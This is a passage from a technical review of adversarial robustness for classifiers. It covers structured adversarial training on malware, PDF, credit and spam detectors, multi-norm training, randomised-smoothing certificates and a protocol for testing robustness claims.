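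The most direct test of structured training is on malware, where the attacks change real files. Erdemir and colleagues trained networks with four dense layers on EMBER's 2,381 features and tested them on 9,000 altered malware files. A greedy attack produced some of these by adding bytes to a file until a known model's score fell below a threshold or the file exceeded 5 MB. The others had a new section containing either 10,000 copies of one byte value or text from a harmless file, such as a Microsoft licence agreement.

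The table compares the training sets, first at an average ℓ2 length of 6.7 and then at whichever length gave the highest detection rate. "Detected" is the share of altered files that the network still classifies as malicious, averaged over six groups of attacks.

| Shape of the training set | Clean accuracy at 6.7 | Detected at 6.7 | Best length | Clean accuracy at best | Detected at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
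| Uniform (ℓ2 ball) | 95.8% | 86.3% | 18 | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Weighted by correlation | 95.9% | 88.2% | 18 | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Weighted by Shapley value | 95.8% | 88.3% | 18 | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Mahalanobis, all files | 96.0% | 87.7% | 18 | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Mahalanobis, benign files | 95.8% | 89.0% | 11 | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Mask | 95.7% | 92.0% | 25 | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 96.6% and the detection rate was 73%. All the defences detect far more altered files, but their clean accuracy is about one point lower.

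At equal length, every structured set beats the uniform ℓ2 ball. When each defence uses its best length, the four shapes derived from the data lead by less than a point, and part of their advantage is higher clean accuracy. With Shapley weights and a length of 11, the network has 96.0% clean accuracy and detects 90.3% of the altered files. At its best detection rate, the uniform defence detects slightly fewer altered files and has clean accuracy half a point lower.

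The mask does much better because it allows changes only to the three groups of features that these attacks affect, so the network doesn't learn to resist changes that the attackers never make. Erdemir and colleagues call this the best case of expert knowledge. It is a sensible benchmark for the other shapes because it shows how much can be gained from knowing which features an attack will change.

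In the two-feature problem, whether a defence helps at all can also depend on knowing which feature the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can change only x₁, by up to 1. The undefended classifier has a robust error of 1.7%. The best classifier against an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has a higher robust error, 10.5%, because it puts most of its weight on x₁, the feature under attack. The best classifier against the masked set, which allows changes only to x₁, has weights (1, 8), a robust error of 1.3% and a clean error of 0.36%.

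On EMBER, the data-derived shapes come close to matching the mask only when the perturbations are small. At a length of 1, the ellipsoid for benign files achieves about three quarters of the mask's improvement over uniform training. This falls to 44% at 11 and 8% at 25, which is about half a standard deviation per feature if spread evenly. Uniform training detects fewer files at 25 than at 18, while the masked network is still improving. The covariance shows which features vary together in ordinary files but not which ones an attacker can change.

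Erdemir and colleagues tested the networks on greedy files that had been built to fool an ordinary network, a tree-based model and a network trained on ordinary ℓ2 perturbations, so the attacks were not adapted to the defences. An attacker with access to the defended network could run the greedy search on it directly, and detection rates would probably be lower against such an attacker.

Leaving out the files built against the ℓ2-trained model barely changes the benign ellipsoid's lead, which is 2.7 points with them and 2.6 without. Including them might seem unfair to the uniform defence, because files that fool one ℓ2-trained network are likely to fool another. At a length of 6.7, the uniform network misses 33.3% of these files, and the undefended network misses 33.7%.

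### PDF files, loans and spam

On PDF malware, training with the ellipsoid also did better than uniform training at the same length. The EvadeML attack got past the ordinary network almost nine times out of ten.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Detected under EvadeML |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Uniform | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis, benign files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

The loss of 1.7 points in clean accuracy raises clean error from 0.48% to 2.17%, about 4.5 times the original rate. For a scanner that checks thousands of ordinary files a day, this could matter more than the gain against a rare attack. Part of the loss may come from the classification threshold. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.99912 to 0.99835, so its distance from a perfect score of 1 less than doubled while the error rate more than quadrupled. Since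 training perturbed only malicious files, it may have made the network too likely to classify files as malicious. Moving the threshold back would then recover some accuracy but reduce detection.

The credit results are too weak to support a choice of shape. The attack, LowProFool, altered 155 records of bad credit risks. At an average length of 0.3, the benign-class ellipsoid detected 69% of them and the uniform defence 66.4%, a difference of about four applicants. At a length of 1, the best structured defence was ahead by about one applicant. The networks also classified clean data poorly. The ordinary network had 69.7% clean accuracy and the networks trained at a length of 1 had about 65%, while approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time, since 70% of applicants in the full dataset are good risks.

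The spam data give a clearer comparison, with 3,885 spammers and 4,386 genuine users in the test set. The attack searches for changes that lower a simple local model's estimate of how suspicious an account is. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of attacked spammers detected.

| Average ℓ2 length | Uniform | Weighted by correlation | Mahalanobis, all accounts | Mahalanobis, genuine accounts |
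|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92.6%, 58.3% | 91.8%, 65.0% | 91.9%, 69.4% | 92.0%, 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.3%, 82.8% | 91.2%, 87.3% | 91.1%, 85.3% | 91.2%, 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 91.1%, 89.6% | 90.6%, 90.7% | 90.5%, 89.8% | 90.5%, 89.1% |
| 1.0 | 90.5%, 87.3% | 89.9%, 92.0% | 89.7%, 93.3% | 89.8%, 92.5% |

The ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy and detected 17.5% of the attacked spammers. Within each row, the structured defences detect more spammers than the uniform one in all but one case. But the uniform defence can detect more when the networks compared have about the same clean accuracy. At a length of 0.7, it has 91.1% clean accuracy and detects 89.6% of the attacked spammers, while the three structured defences at 0.5 have almost the same clean accuracy and detect 85.3% to 87.3%. Structured training is worth the extra effort here mainly for a defender who wants a detection rate above 90%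 and accepts a clean accuracy below 91%.

Equal ℓ2 length is therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence, because defenders care about clean accuracy, and training against perturbations of the same length but different shapes can reduce it by different amounts. A better comparison is to train networks against each shape at many budgets and plot clean accuracy against detection.

Erdemir and colleagues also tested the spam networks against PGD in an ordinary ℓ2 ball, the attack that uniform training is meant to resist. The ellipsoid-trained networks did better here too. With a training length of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.5, they detected 61.75% of spammers, compared with 30.5% for the uniform network. This is surprising because, in a linear model with unlimited data, the defence that matches the attack should perform best.

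The ellipsoid training probably did better because it included some longer perturbations. The two methods matched only in average length, and if the training used the paper's rescaling formula, which is not a true projection, the ellipsoid mostly determined each perturbation's length. The uniform network performs well against attacks up to the length it trained on, with 89.05% detection at 0.3, but fails abruptly beyond that, so even a few longer training examples could help at 0.5. When uniform training also used a length of 0.5, the ellipsoid's lead at that attack budget shrank from 31 points to 1.5. A version of the ellipsoid training that also enforced the ordinary ℓ2 limit led by 17 points in the first comparison, so length probably explains much of the advantage but perhaps not all.

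### Structured training on images

For images, there is much more evidence about structured attacks than about training on them. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using their nuclear-norm attacks in adversarial training to make networks robust to the blur-like changes these attacks produce. They show that networks trained against ℓp attacks remain vulnerable to nuclear-norm attacks, but their tests don't measure how much nuclear-norm training would improve robustness or reduce accuracy.

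The linear case gives some idea of what to expect from neural networks. Training against a nuclear norm ball subtracts ε times the largest singular value of the weight matrix from every margin, so it favours weights spread over many singular directions. Natural images are close to low rank, so much of their useful signal may lie in the directions that this training penalises most, and clean accuracy could fall. Training against the group norm penalises the patch with the largest weights, which encourages a classifier to use evidence from the whole image. This is a reasonable way to resist a sticker if the object fills more than one patch.

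Pixel weights are a milder change to the usual ℓ∞ set. *Generalist++* (2025) includes pixel-reweighted adversarial training among its baselines for improving clean accuracy. The idea is similar to the weighted norms for malware, but image classifiers can recognise an object anywhere in the picture, so the weights have to depend on the image instead of being the same for all images.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a perturbation set with no fixed shape. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* trains on images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Projecting onto this set is not simple, so the attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the distance. Each step takes more computation because it requires gradients through the distance network as well as the classifier. The main hope is that the classifier will also resist attacks that were not used in training. However,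 the method depends on the distance network being accurate. If that network assigns a small distance to a change that alters the image's class, training teaches the classifier to ignore the change.

Some changes to a photograph, such as different weather or lighting, are hard to describe as a small added δ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as a basic limitation of norm-bounded training. A network can be trained on these changes directly, but this can reduce its robustness to other perturbations. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started with an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended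 to reduce ℓp robustness.

### Why robustness to one norm can exclude another

Training on several norms at once creates a similar conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable. Their proof uses a distribution from Tsipras and colleagues that has one strong feature and many weak ones.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can flip the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but has little effect on the weak ones. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, flipping them all would take an ℓ1 budget of 600.

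An input whose strong feature points to class +1 and whose weak features point to class −1 could be a class +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a class −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. The two cases look identical and are equally likely, so whichever label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same holds when the strong feature starts out wrong. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, so no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across them, which a classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves.

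The result depends on the budgets as well as the norms. With a smaller ℓ1 budget, the strong feature would survive both attacks.

### Early results on several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of training on several perturbation sets. The "max" strategy attacks each example with every norm and trains on the most damaging result. The "avg" strategy averages the training loss over all the results. Both need a separate search for each norm, so an update with three ten-step attacks takes about 31 gradient computations.

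The table shows their MNIST results for budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
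| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If one network could match the best single-norm result against each of the three attacks, and its errors fell on the same images each time, it would withstand all three on 71.8% of images. The best result actually achieved was almost 20 percentage points lower.

Part of this gap comes from gradient masking, where a network's gradients stop being useful to an attack even though the network is not robust. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. ℓ∞ training produced filters that do not respond to pixel values below about 0.3, which blocks small changes to black pixels. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can activate these filters by raising a few pixels well above 0.3, but the filter's gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. During joint training, the ℓ1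 and ℓ2 attacks therefore failed to find damaging perturbations, and the network did not learn to resist them. Tramèr and Boneh discovered the weakness with attacks that use only the network's decisions, not its gradients.

Masking is less likely to take this form on colour photographs, where few pixels are exactly 0. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.8 in ℓ1, a network trained with the max strategy had 91.2% clean accuracy and withstood both attacks on 61.1% of images. Training on ℓ1 alone gave 90.8% and 53.1%, while training on ℓ∞ alone gave 92.0% and 16.4%. Joint training therefore had little effect on clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was 5.3 points lower under ℓ∞ and 3.7 points lower under ℓ1 than for networks trained on that norm alone.

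### Cheaper and better multi-norm training

Later researchers tried to make the search more effective or reduce the computation it needs. Maini and colleagues (2020) combined the norms in a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, it computes the steepest move for every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Croce and Hein's extreme-norm training, E-AT, uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and picks one at random for each batch, so it takes about as much computation as training on a single norm. It can leave out ℓ2 because a nearly linear network that resists both attacks is also robust on the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, which contains the usual ℓ2 ball.

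Jiang and Singh found that fine-tuning an ℓ∞-robust network on ℓ1 attacks destroys much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch. Their method, RAMP, attacks each image in both norms and trains on the more damaging result, as in the max strategy. To help preserve the network's existing robustness, it also penalizes differences between the network's outputs under the two attacks, but only for images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. When training from scratch, RAMP also mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update, to help maintain clean accuracy.

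Jiang and Singh say they chose ℓ1 and ℓ∞ because these balls have the largest volumes. But at their budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the ℓ1 ball is the smallest. The d-th roots of the volumes in d = 3,072 dimensions are 0.021, 0.037 and 0.063, respectively. The choice is still sensible for the reason E-AT gives.

At those budgets, RAMP trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% accuracy against all three norms. Fine-tuning already robust networks raised accuracy against all three to as much as 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Jin and colleagues trained a similar small network against ℓ∞ alone and got 82.41% clean and 47.1% robust accuracy. Protection against two more norms therefore seems to lower accuracy by only a few points, although a better single-norm method in the same paper reached 83.79% clean and 52.4% robust accuracy.

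Jin and colleagues (2026) also added their weight-correlation penalty to RAMP and compared the combination with earlier methods at two sets of budgets, both with an ℓ1 budget of 12.

| Budgets for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
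| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP with penalty | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | Tramèr and Boneh | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP with penalty | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

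The gains from 2019 to 2026 were modest. With the smaller budgets, accuracy against all three norms rose by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.5. With the larger budgets, they rose by 1.9 and 0.3 points.

E-AT does poorly with the larger budgets because the convex hull of its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.61, which covers an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but not 1.5. With the larger budgets, training without ℓ2 attacks therefore leaves the network vulnerable to them, although its clean accuracy is about nine points higher than that of the other methods.

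The combined score in the last column is also a weaker test of robustness to several norms than it appears. With the smaller budgets, it equals the ℓ1 column in every row, so the network withstands all three attacks whenever it withstands the ℓ1 attack. With the larger budgets, it almost equals the ℓ2 column. In each case, one attack is so much stronger than the others that a method can improve the combined score only by improving against that attack.

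The combined score would be more informative if the three budgets reduced a reference network's accuracy equally. One could measure the smallest perturbation in each norm that fools an undefended network on each input, then set the budgets in proportion to the medians. Matching the budgets directly by that network's accuracy wouldn't work, because its accuracy is almost zero at all of them.

Even the definition of the combined score varies. *Generalist++* defines "union" robustness as the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which can be much higher than the share of images classified correctly under both. The ℓ2-trained MNIST network of Tramèr and Boneh would score 36% by that definition, although it classifies at most 0.4% of images correctly under both attacks.

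*Auto-ART* (2026) proposes extending joint training to more kinds of perturbation, starting with ℓ∞ attacks and gradually adding ℓ2, ℓ1, spatial and semantic ones. This order may help the network keep what it has learned, but because semantic and ℓp training conflict, adding the spatial and semantic attacks will probably be harder than adding another norm.

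## Certifying and testing the trained model

When an attack fails, either the model is robust on that input or the search was too weak. A certificate proves that no perturbation in the set changes the model's prediction on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

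### Smoothing with shaped noise

The dual norm gives an exact certificate for a linear classifier. For a large network, the usual method is randomised smoothing, which replaces the network f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class.

Suppose there are two classes, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction, and f gives the more common class with probability p. Moving the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The worst case is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. The answer of g stays the same as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays positive, so the certificate covers every δ with

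‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Now let the noise have covariance S. If we measure inputs in the variable u = S^(−1/2)x, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and f is simply a different function of u. The certificate above then applies with σ = 1 and S^(−1/2)δ in place of δ, which gives

√(δᵀS⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

This is an ellipsoid whose attack matrix is S. To certify a model against an attacker with attack matrix A, we should therefore use noise with covariance proportional to A.

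The table applies this to the classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ at (2, 0.5), the mean of class +1.

| Noise | p | Certified set | Reach in x₁ | Reach in x₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, σ = 0.5 | 97.4% | disc | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.96 |
| S = Σ | 99.8% | ellipse | 2.83 | 0.71 | 6.28 |

Both sets touch the decision boundary, so enlarging either one without changing its shape would make it cross the boundary. Only the disc includes a decrease of 0.9 in x₂, and only the ellipse includes a decrease of 2 in x₁.

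For a network, we have to estimate p from samples. If f gives the same class on all of 100,000 noisy copies of an input, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, so Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 3.8. With isotropic Gaussian noise, the largest radius that this many samples can certify at this confidence level is therefore about 3.8σ. Certifying a large set requires a large σ, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

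### Whether volume is a fair measure

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proposes two ways to compare certificates of different shapes. Under the first, one certificate is superior to another if its set contains the other's. The second compares volumes using a "proxy radius", the radius of the ball with the same volume. In the example, neither set contains the other, but the ellipse has the larger proxy radius, 1.41 compared with 0.97 for the disc.

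ANCER chooses noise separately for each input, with a separate standard deviation for each pixel. It looks for the largest proxy radius for which the ellipsoid still contains the best round certificate for that input. The table shows averages over test images, counting misclassified images as zero. The ℓ1 rows use uniform noise, which gives a stretched ℓ1 ball instead of an ellipsoid.

| Test | Noise | Certified radius | Proxy radius |
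|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | round, same for all inputs | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | round, tuned to each input | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ANCER | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | same for all pixels and inputs | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | same for all pixels, tuned to each input | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | ANCER | 0.730 | 1.513 |

On CIFAR-10, both the proxy radius and the certified ℓ1 radius improve. On ImageNet, the proxy radius doubles but the certified ℓ1 radius hardly changes, so the extra volume gives almost no further protection against an ordinary ℓ1 attacker.

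A linear classifier shows where the extra volume comes from. The largest axis-aligned ellipsoid that doesn't cross its boundary has a reach in feature i proportional to 1/|wᵢ|. The ellipsoid is long in features with small weights and short in those with large weights, which are the ones an ℓ2 attacker changes most. A single pixel with almost no weight can make the volume enormous, so a large volume may mean only that the model gives many pixels little weight.

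*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) also maximises volume, but for boxes that give each feature its own limit. Erdemir and colleagues note that this method certifies already trained networks and ignores correlations in the data. In the example, the largest square that keeps the label allows changes of up to 0.8 in each feature. The largest box allows up to 2 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂, and has 56% more area. It has the same weakness as the ellipse, since it protects x₂ less than the square does.

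I think it is better to fix the attack matrix first and report the largest budget ε for which the attacker's ellipsoid fits inside the certified set. The disc in the example scores 0.97 against an ℓ2 attacker, and the ellipse scores 0.71. Against an attacker with A = Σ, the disc still scores 0.97, but the ellipse scores 2.83.

### Noise that depends on the input

The smoothing proof assumes that g uses the same noise at x and at x + δ. If the noise depends on the input, the attacker's perturbation can also change the noise.

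Suppose f outputs A between −1 and 1 on a line and B everywhere else. At x = 0, with σ = 0.5, f outputs A 95% of the time, which certifies every change up to 0.84. But if the rule for choosing σ gives 2 at x = 0.4, f outputs A only 38% of the time there, so the smoothed output is B even though the change of 0.4 is well within the certified range.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by storing earlier inputs and their certified sets, a method they adapt from Alfarra and colleagues (2020). The system compares each new input with the stored sets to prevent contradictory answers. For their reported results, it abstained whenever two certified sets intersected, which was rare.

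The memory makes the system consistent with its earlier answers, but an attacker will often submit only the altered input. If the system has never processed the original, it has no stored certificate to apply to the altered input. Certified accuracy measured on clean test images therefore overstates the protection against such an attacker. The results also depend on the order of the inputs, and the memory takes longer to search as it grows.

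*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the change of variables beyond Gaussian noise. If isotropic noise gives a certificate for an ℓp ball, multiplying that noise by an invertible matrix gives a certificate for the ball stretched by the same matrix. Laplace noise, for example, can certify weighted ℓ1 balls. The paper's matrix Σ multiplies the noise, so its diagonal entries are standard deviations, not variances.

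UCAN, the method of Hong and colleagues, can use a neural network to choose the scale of the noise and an average offset for each pixel. The proof holds if the offset is fixed, but an offset that depends on the input can make the certificate meaningless. If two neighbouring points lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary and the offset pushes each one away from it, both get a large certificate even though they have different labels. The main theorem doesn't cover input-dependent offsets, and Hong and colleagues argue separately that noise chosen for each certification is sound.

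They report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. This gain is relative, so it would raise a certified accuracy of 10%, for example, to about 28%.

### Certificates for the spam data

Noise with a fixed covariance estimated from the training data avoids the problem of input-dependent noise. Erdemir and colleagues used such noise to certify their spam detectors, and also adapted a method based on linear programming. That method bounds the input to every ReLU unit over the perturbation set. If a unit's input can be either positive or negative, the method replaces the unit's bent line with the triangle that encloses it. It then computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other class, and a positive bound proves that the label cannot change. The calculation depends on the set's shape only through its dual norm, so switching from a ball to an ellipsoid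 takes little extra work.

The table shows the share of inputs certified for two networks, one trained on an ℓ2 ball and the other on the ellipsoid for genuine accounts.

| Method and set | Ball-trained | Ellipsoid-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program, uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Linear program, weighted by correlation | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Linear program, Mahalanobis, all accounts | 80.2% | 81.3% |
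| Smoothing, round noise | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| Smoothing, covariance of all accounts | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| Smoothing, covariance of genuine accounts | 66.5% | 90.1% |

Each row applies the same test to both networks, and the ellipsoid-trained network does better in every row. Erdemir and colleagues also compare the rows and conclude that non-uniform sets give tighter certificates. This doesn't follow, because the linear programs use the same ε of 0.3 for sets of different sizes. With standardised features, the Mahalanobis set for all accounts is never larger in volume than the ℓ2 ball with the same ε, and is usually much smaller.

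The correlation-weighted row is harder to explain. By the paper's formula, no weight exceeds 1, so the weighted set should contain the unweighted one and be at least as hard to certify. Yet weighting raises the success rate from 34.7% to 76.8% for one network and from 43.0% to 78.4% for the other. The experiment probably used a different scaling or norm for one of the two sets.

Their smoothing theorem also mistakenly uses quantiles of the χ distribution instead of the normal quantile. The mistake is harmless because it makes the certified set too small but never too large. With the 31 spam features and p = 0.99, the printed formula gives a radius of 1.72 instead of 2.33.

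### From ℓ1 and ℓ∞ to the norms between them

A model can also inherit certificates for some norms from certificates for others. As the comparison of perturbation sets showed, a linear classifier that is constant on an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball is constant on their convex hull. Croce and Hein calculate the largest ℓp ball inside this hull for every p. If the two radii are ε₁ and ε∞ and their ratio is a whole number, the ℓp radius is

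ε₁^(1/p) · ε∞^(1 − 1/p).

Other ratios require a small correction. In the two-feature problem, the classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ at (2, 0.5) withstands ℓ1 changes up to 1 and ℓ∞ changes up to 0.8. The corrected formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.97, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The union of the two balls would guarantee only 0.82. In 3,072 dimensions, the hull's ℓ2 radius can be up to 5.3 times the union's.

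Croce and Hein apply this to ReLU networks, which are linear within a flat-walled region around each input. They compute the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the input to the nearest wall or decision boundary. Since the region is convex, it contains the convex hull of the two balls with these radii, and the argument for linear classifiers holds there.

The size of the linear region therefore limits the guarantee. The training method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty when the region's boundaries or decision boundaries come too close to a training point in either norm. The paper reports the first networks with non-trivial provable robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together.

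### Attacks of other shapes

A certificate covers only the set of perturbations assumed in its proof. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured robustness outside the set used in training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, then tested each network against all five at six or seven budgets per type, for a total of 32 attacks.

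Three of the perturbation types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The fourth limits the largest change in the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, so the set of perturbations it allows is close to an ℓ∞ ball in a different basis. The fifth, elastic deformation, moves pixels to nearby positions along a smooth field.

Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Training against elastic attacks at budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered it under all the other types. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did, and higher accuracy under everything else. This is some evidence for training against ℓ2 attacks by default when the attack is unknown. However, every attack tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

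The choice of budgets could have reversed some of these comparisons. Kang and colleagues recommend a range that starts with a budget so small that training against it barely changes clean accuracy, and ends with one that greatly reduces accuracy even after adversarial training, or confuses people. When they deliberately chose unequal ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were. A follow-up benchmark, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), accounts for this by dividing a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of models trained against that attack.

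ℓ∞-trained networks are weak against ℓ2 attacks because much of the ℓ2 ball lies outside the ℓ∞ ball used in training. With the customary CIFAR-10 budgets, about four fifths of the ℓ2 ball's volume is outside, in caps where a few pixels change by more than 8/255. Training inside the ℓ∞ ball does not directly constrain the model's predictions in these caps.

Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, ran the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack on networks with and without adversarial training. With adversarial training, most of the adversarial examples moved from the ℓ∞ ball to the caps but stayed at the same ℓ2 distance from the original image.

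### Tests that rank models differently

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared 45 adversarially trained networks and three ordinary ones on MNIST. They used three single-step attacks, five budgets and three random seeds. Besides accuracy, they measured how far an attack moved each image's representation in the network's last hidden layer, and whether the clean image was still among the attacked image's ten nearest neighbours.

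When each network faced the attack it was trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But at the three largest budgets, their representations moved more than those of any other defended networks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry capture different aspects of robustness.

Most of the disagreement comes from a weak attack. The usual single-step ℓ∞ attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by ε. The paper's "ℓ∞" attack instead divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε. At a budget of 8/255, its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the sign method. The next table gives the accuracies at the largest budgets, 32/255 for the sign and "ℓ∞" attacks and 2 for ℓ2.

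| Trained against | Clean | Loss under own attack | Accuracy under sign method | Accuracy under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | – | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Sign method | 85.9% | 32.6 points | 53.3% | 38.9% |
| ℓ2 | 89.7% | 39.8 points | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| "ℓ∞" | 91.4% | 17.3 points | 19.2% | 24.8% |

When all the networks face the same attack, the "ℓ∞" networks are the least accurate of the defended ones, which matches the ranking from the representation measures. This holds for all three attacks at every budget except the smallest. Ismalej and colleagues also point out that their matched tests differed in difficulty. The representation measures may still help show when a test is too easy, but the networks were small and trained on only 1,000 images.

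### A test protocol

These results, together with the faulty attacks described earlier, suggest the following procedure:

1. State the perturbation set in full, including the units, the matrix and the budget, and check that its perturbations keep the true label. Run the attack on a linear classifier first, where the dual norm gives the right answer. On the covariance ellipse with ε = 1.457, it should lower the score 2x₁ + 8x₂ by 4.12.
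2. Attack the model inside this set with at least two algorithms, such as PGD and Frank–Wolfe, from several random starts. Count an input as robust only if it withstands every attempt.
3. Sweep the budget from zero until accuracy reaches zero.
4. Test other shapes, including at least one that played no part in designing the defence, over budget ranges of comparable strength.
5. Report clean accuracy next to every robust accuracy, and include an undefended model with the same architecture. If a certificate is available, report certified accuracy for the same set and budget.
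6. Look for gradient masking.

The sweep matters because the better of two models can depend on the budget. In the two-feature problem, the undefended classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ has a robust error of 0.56% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, while the classifier that is most robust at a budget of 0.5 has an error of 0.99%. Their errors are almost equal at 0.25, and at 0.5 the undefended classifier has twice the other's error.

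The sweep also helps to detect gradient masking. If accuracy levels off above zero or rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing, since a large enough perturbation can turn any image into one of another class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists other signs, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random sampling that finds errors where gradient attacks find none. PGD and Frank–Wolfe both follow gradients, so masking can make both fail. A tester should therefore add an attack that uses only the model's decisions, like the one that revealed gradient masking in the MNIST networks of Tramèr and Boneh, and perturbations computed on a separately trained network. If either succeeds on inputs where the gradient attacks failed, those inputs count as errors.
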